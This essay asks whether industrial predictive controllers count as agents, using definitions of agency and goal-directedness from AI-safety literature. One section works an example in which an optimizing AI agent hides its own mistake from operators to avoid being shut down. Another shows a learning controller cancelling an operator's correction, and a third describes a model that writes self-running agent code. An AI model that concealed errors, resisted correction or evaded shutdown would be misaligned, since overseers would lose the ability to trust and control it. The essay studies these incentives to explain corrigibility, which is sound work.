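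There is no agreed definition of "agent" that would settle the question. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the disagreement to the early days of the term and quotes Wooldridge and Jennings, who wrote in 1995 that the term "defies attempts to produce a single universally accepted definition". Researchers have since proposed tests precise enough to apply to a controller, but the tests give different results.

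### Predicting the controller from its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. He called this the intentional stance. The alternatives are to predict the system from the laws of physics or from knowledge of its design.

The intentional stance works well for a predictive controller. On the paper machine described earlier, operators who thought in terms of separate feedback loops were baffled when the controller let one moisture drift off target. Someone who assumed the controller was trying to keep both errors small could have predicted this. But an engineer can learn the same thing by reading the program, because it consists of a model, an objective and a routine that uses the model to optimize the objective.

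In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett argues that attributing a goal to a system should not only yield useful predictions but also unify behavior that has no single mechanism in common. For example, an animal seeks food in many ways, and a physiologist would probably find nothing that all of them share and other behavior lacks. A furnace controller also has several ways to hold a temperature, depending on which valves are free to move, but the same optimization routine produces them all, so it fits Bennett's condition less well than an animal does. A trained neural network might fit it better if it pursued an aim by many routes that nobody could trace to a single mechanism.

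#### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer compares two explanations of a system's behavior $b$. A device reacts to its inputs according to a fixed rule, while an agent usually takes the best action for some goal. If both explanations start out equally likely, then

$$P(\text{agent}\mid b)=\frac{P(b\mid\text{agent})}{P(b\mid\text{agent})+P(b\mid\text{device})}.$$

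They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained four balloons. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, the agent explanation fit about 940 times better. When it ran in circles or turned at each wall, the device explanation fit better. The observer considered only four goals, one per balloon, so it could not consider "avoid walls" as a goal.

A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when the room is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". The tank controller in the first worked example is also borderline, because its whole optimization amounts to the rule "drain the measured excess, up to 1 unit".

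The reaction rule becomes enormous for a larger controller. With a linear model and a quadratic objective, the controller follows a different linear formula for each set of active limits. If it has 20 valves, each can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, which already allows about 3.5 billion combinations. Describing the controller by its goal takes only the model, the objective and the limits, so an observer who thinks of devices as lists of reactions will classify it as an agent.

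The answer changes if the observer counts any program as a device, since the controller's own software is a program. Orseau and colleagues note that describing an agent as a device then makes the description longer by at most the length of a program that does the optimizing. In their account, the result depends on the observer's assumptions and knowledge.

Their test also doesn't show whether a system searches for the highest-scoring action. They note that AlphaGo's policy network plays Go at a high level without any search, and that the goal of winning still describes it far more simply than a list of its weights does. A network trained to copy a predictive controller would likewise score about the same on the test as the controller.

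### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule that leads from measurements to actions, if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

To apply this to a controller, suppose that opening a valve by 1 unit warms a room by 1 degree, and the target is 1 degree above the current temperature. Someone then rewires the heater so that opening the valve by 1 unit cools the room by 1 degree.

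| Case | Distance from target at successive steps | What adapts |
|---|---|---|
| The model stays the same | 1, 2, 4, 8 | Nothing |
| Engineers refit the model | Doubles until the refit, then 0 | The engineers and the controller together |
| The controller learns online | 1, 2, 0 | The controller |

In the first case, the controller opens the valve further at every step. It isn't an agent under this definition, because its moves change in response to the readings while the rule for computing the moves stays the same.

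If engineers run a new plant test and correct the sign in the model, the rule does change. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about a thermostat. It doesn't adapt to a reversed heater, but its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would be reversed. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore counts as an agent. The training process of a reinforcement learning system also counts as one, although the finished policy generally doesn't.

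A controller that learns online can correct itself. After its first move, it divides the measured change, −1 degree, by the move, +1 unit, and gets a gain of −1. It then closes the valve by 2 units and reaches the target. A real controller would need several moves to distinguish the new gain from noise, and might never learn it if it explored too little.

Even this result depends on how the observer draws the diagram, because Kenton's method needs someone to label which variables are mechanisms, such as a policy, and which are ordinary events. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the definition leaves this choice open, so the same system can pass or fail depending on the labels. For example, an observer could treat the learning controller as one large rule that maps its entire history of measurements to its next move, and that rule never changes.

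The test also bears on the claim that an argmax loop is harmless because its predictor only predicts. Kenton and colleagues analyze a common reinforcement learning design in which a critic, optimized only for accuracy, estimates the reward for each action, and an actor takes the action with the highest estimate. Together, the two parts steer the world toward high reward, so someone who models the critic as the sole agent could wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world. A fitted model and an optimizer divide prediction and action selection in a similar way.

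A planner built around a language model may meet this definition of an agent without retraining. If someone adds to its prompt that the heater now cools, its forecasts can change at once, which can change its choices. People clearly count as agents under this definition partly because they also adapt when told about a change.

### Measuring goal-directedness by degree

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a number. They take a goal, expressed as a utility function $U$, and ask how much better an observer can predict the system's choices by assuming that it pursues $U$ than by guessing at random. For a single choice among $n$ actions, the measure is

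$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\log \pi_\beta(a\mid s)-\log\tfrac1n\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the system's actual policy. The comparison policy $\pi_\beta$ chooses action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,s]}$. A higher $\beta$ means more reliable pursuit of the goal, zero means random choice, and a negative value means choosing badly on purpose.

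Suppose a controller can either heat or cool a room that is too cold half the time and too warm the other half. Its score is $\log 2\approx0.69$ if it always makes the right choice, 0.19 if it is right 80% of the time, and zero if it chooses at random.

If the equipment is reversed but the controller's model is not updated, the controller makes the wrong choice every time. Its goal-directedness score is still 0.69, the maximum, because the goal predicts its behavior as well as before, with the sign reversed. Kenton's test, however, classifies this controller as a non-agent. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version of the measure, which would give −0.69.

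A high score doesn't mean a system is dangerous. The largest possible score grows with the number of options, since a larger problem gives more chances to see evidence of a goal. The maximum is about 1,303 per decision for the olefins plant, with 283 inputs at 100 positions each, and about 1,151 for a 100-token paragraph. The plant's controller, which can only set valves, could therefore outscore a system that writes persuasive letters.

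The score also depends on which variable the observer tests. A controller can score high for the temperature of a reactor and zero for the price of oil, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is always zero for anything the system's decisions can't affect. An observer may miss an aim they never think to test for. For a refinery, the variables to test are those in the objective, but for an AI agent they could include its own continued operation.

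### Returning a plant to manual control

Whatever a predictive controller is computing, an operator can take it out of service by changing its mode at the control console. The controller then stops sending targets to the basic loops. Typically each loop keeps its last target until the operator enters a new one, which avoids a sudden change in the plant. The operator can also switch a single loop to manual and set its valve directly. In many plants the loops check for a regular signal from the MPC computer and revert to their own settings if it stops, so a crash has much the same effect as switching the controller off.

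A controller counteracts some of what people do. If an operator cools a reactor by opening a valve the controller doesn't operate, the temperature falls below target. The controller treats this as a disturbance and adds heat, just as a thermostat turns up the heating when someone opens a window.

A learning controller can even cancel a correction to its own actions. Kenton and colleagues note that when a person can override an agent's decisions, the agent's best policy generally depends on how the overriding works. Suppose an operator halves every valve move the controller requests. If the controller learns the effect of its requests as it runs, its estimate of that effect will fall by half, and it will request moves twice as large. It needs no model of the operator to do this. Engineers can prevent the doubling by fitting the model to the valve's actual position and capping the size of each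 move.

Switching the controller off is different, because its model has no variable for whether the controller is running. Every forecast assumes the controller will carry out the plan to the end of the horizon, so no plan scores better for keeping it in service. None of the settings it can adjust operates the off switch, either.

Even with a limited set of actions, the controller can make moves that affect whether operators turn it off. But its model leaves out their reactions, so the search can't favor a move for preventing shutdown.

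#### A predictor that can forecast its own shutdown

A general predictor lacks this protection because its training data describe companies canceling projects and engineers shutting down programs. It can therefore forecast which actions would lead people to stop the system it is part of, even if that system can only set a chiller's temperature.

Suppose an agent scores 1 point for finishing a job and discovers a mistake in its earlier work. If it reports the mistake, there is a 20% chance that its operators stop it before it finishes. If it hides the mistake, they let it finish, but working around the mistake lowers its score to 0.95. The forecast scores are 0.8 for reporting and 0.95 for hiding, so an agent that picks the action with the highest forecast score will hide the mistake. The incentive to hide it comes from the job and an accurate forecast, even though nobody gave the agent a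 wish to survive.

A designer could restore MPC's assumption on purpose by scoring each action as if the system were certain to keep running:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,v(Y)\mid do(a),\,do(\text{running})\,\big].$$

Reporting now scores 1 and hiding scores 0.95, so the loop reports the mistake. This removes the reward for avoiding shutdown, but it also means the agent doesn't prepare for being stopped and could break the switch by accident. The designer would also have to cover every form of stopping, including a revoked password, a canceled budget and an instruction to do something else.

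The predictor and the loop around it need separate analysis. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* considers an ideal predictor whose only objective is to forecast the next piece of text accurately, with no term for a shutdown button. Answers meant to prevent shutdown would be biased forecasts, which an ideal predictor by definition doesn't make. Ordinary software around it could then handle the shutdown. The argument is sound for such a predictor, but training may have produced something else. The argument also doesn't cover an argmax loop that uses the accurate forecasts to choose actions, as in the example of the hidden mistake.

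Model predictive control shows that a system can search for the action with the best forecast, plan ahead and hold its targets against disturbances without resisting being switched off. Choosing actions this way therefore does not by itself produce resistance to correction. The models in industrial controllers leave out shutdown, so these controllers don't show what happens when a system's forecasts include shutdown and its actions can influence it. They also provide no evidence about whether a trained predictor acquires aims of its own, because nobody expects simple predictors like a table of valve responses to have any.

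### Agent, tool or neither

One view is that a predictive controller is an agent with a narrow scope. Wooldridge and Jennings described a weak notion of agency with four properties: autonomy, interaction with other agents, timely response to the environment, and taking the initiative toward a goal. A predictive controller has at least three of them, since it runs unattended, responds to measurements and acts before a forecast problem occurs. It lacks the beliefs, intentions and obligations that their stronger notion requires. The best argument for this view is that it correctly implies that a controller can become more dangerous as its scope grows. In the example of the hidden mistake, the loop was the same as MPC's, and the only difference was that the predictor had learned about operators.

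Others would call the controller a tool, because people choose its objective, fit its model and list the valves it may move. When the plant changes, a controller with a fixed model doesn't adapt until engineers intervene. This view is useful in practice because it identifies what people need to keep under their control. However, Kenton and colleagues argue that when the aim is to detect goal-directed behavior, the relevant system often includes the process that created it. In a refinery, that larger system consists mostly of engineers. If an AI system collects its own data, retrains itself and proposes its own actions, the larger system may contain hardly any people, and calling the AI system a tool would be misleading.

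A third view is that the label "agent" matters less than how strongly a system searches and what it searches over. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on Dennett's idea, recommends that people stop arguing about whether AI systems will "be agents". Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* makes the best-known case for focusing on the search instead.

#### Veedrac's argument

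The essay describes a fictional language model that has no wants and no memory, and can't think coherently for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model's answer is to buy them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model outputs a short program that prompts a language model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

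In Veedrac's story, the model has no hidden motive. Training made it good at producing effective answers, and a program that acts is one. If the user runs the program, it might crash or place a dozen orders. Veedrac also imagines copies of the model detecting that they are badly coordinated and building a system that improves itself. Forbidding the model to call itself doesn't help, because it can suggest calling a different model. On this argument, powerful optimization makes dangerous options available, and an agent is merely an efficient way to use them. A dog is also an agent, but it isn't dangerous in this way because it isn't strongly optimized.

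In the comments on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, one commenter objects that most extremely optimized outputs are harmless, such as an atomically precise measurement of a piece of wood, which is just a number. Veedrac replies that this output is safe because its domain is so limited, and that a similar demand in a wide domain would be dangerous. MPC supports both points. With a linear model, the optimizer finds the best possible plan, but that plan is still only a list of valve positions. Strong search is therefore not enough to create the danger without a wide domain.

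Another commenter argues that optimization can't be separated from agency, because a system has to keep thinking while it carries out a plan. MPC is a good example. In the tank with an unmodeled inflow of 0.4 per step, a plan to drain 1 unit three times and then stop leaves the level 1.2 above target and rising. Repeatedly measuring and replanning brings the level down to 0.4 above target and holds it there, so acting and observing are part of what makes the controller effective. But the code that repeats the loop is short, while the model takes weeks of work, which fits Veedrac's claim that the agent part can be crude if it calls on something capable.

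The same commenter complains that the essay reads more like a story than an argument. This is fair for the later steps, because the essay doesn't show how likely the copies are to coordinate instead of crashing. The opening step is much easier to accept, because language models now routinely write programs that call other models. In the story, the user reads the program and decides not to run it, but an argmax loop with permission to run code would have no human review unless its designer added it.
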